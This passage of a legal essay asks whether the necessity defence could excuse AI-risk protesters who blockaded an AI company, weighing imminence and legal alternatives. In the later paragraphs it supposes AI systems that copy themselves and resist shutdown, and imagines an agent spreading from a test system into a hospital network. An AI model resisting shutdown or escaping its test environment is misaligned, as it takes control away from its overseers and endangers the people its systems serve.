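Even if a court accepts that AI may well kill everyone, the defendant still has to show that there was an emergency. A judge deciding on an injunction asks how likely the harm is, but a necessity defence also depends on how soon the harm would happen. *People v. Lovercamp* (1974) shows how strict this requirement can be. Two women escaped from a California prison after other inmates threatened to sexually assault them. The appeals court allowed a limited defence for prisoners who face a specific threat of death or serious injury in the immediate future, have no time to go to court, and either have no time to complain or know from experience that complaining is futile.

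Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". If she could prove a 20% chance of extinction within three years of the blockade, spread evenly over that time, the chance on any particular day would be about 1 in 5,500. The total risk would be appalling, but nobody had evidence that anything would happen on the Saturday of the blockade.

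The necessity defence requires an emergency partly because people with more time have more legal alternatives. A hiker in a blizzard can't ask a court for permission to enter a cabin, but someone who fears a disaster in three years can campaign, sue the company or lobby for a ban. ControlAI, an advocacy group, briefs members of Congress on superintelligence and wants them to make building it a crime. Kaufmyn said after her conviction that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". These efforts may fail, but courts don't usually treat political defeat as proof that no legal alternative exists. If they did, opponents of abortion, oil drilling or vaccines could claim necessity after losing a vote.

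### When the last chance comes before the danger

The best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson imagines a ship that springs a slow leak soon after leaving port, and a captain who unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship won't be in danger of sinking for two days, but by then it will be too far from land to return safely. If the crew must wait until the danger is imminent, they may not mutiny until it is too late to get back to port safely.

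AI could pose the same problem. If a system can copy itself widely and resist shutdown, the last chance to stop it may pass months before it harms anybody. Reichstadter made this argument in December 2025, when he wrote that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people could still act. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for states to adapt, does not separately require that the harm be imminent. The test is whether the defendant believed that the crime was necessary to avoid the harm, so a court applying the Code could excuse Robinson's crew.

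The reply is a persuasive objection to measuring an emergency only by how soon the harm will happen, but it helps Kaufmyn much less. The crew know roughly when the ship will be too far out, and their mutiny turns it around. Kaufmyn would have had to show that the last chance to prevent extinction was close in February 2025, and that chaining the doors would make use of it. If nobody knows which day is the last, every day counts as an emergency, and the defence would let anyone block an AI company's doors at any time.

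Uncertainty about the deadline is still a good reason to hurry. If each day had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last on which people could prevent the disaster, waiting a year would mean about a 31% chance of missing the deadline. That is a strong argument for campaigning now, but it doesn't show that committing a crime would work better.

The defence would suit an engineer who saw an AI agent copying itself from a test system into a hospital's network, could not reach anybody in charge, and broke into a locked server room to cut the power. The harm would be minutes away, the only damage would be a broken door, and cutting the power would stop the attack. The danger to the patients would be enough for the defence, so the engineer would not have to persuade the jury that AI could kill everyone. But an engineer who had caused the escape by connecting the test system to the internet might lose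 the defence for having contributed to the emergency.
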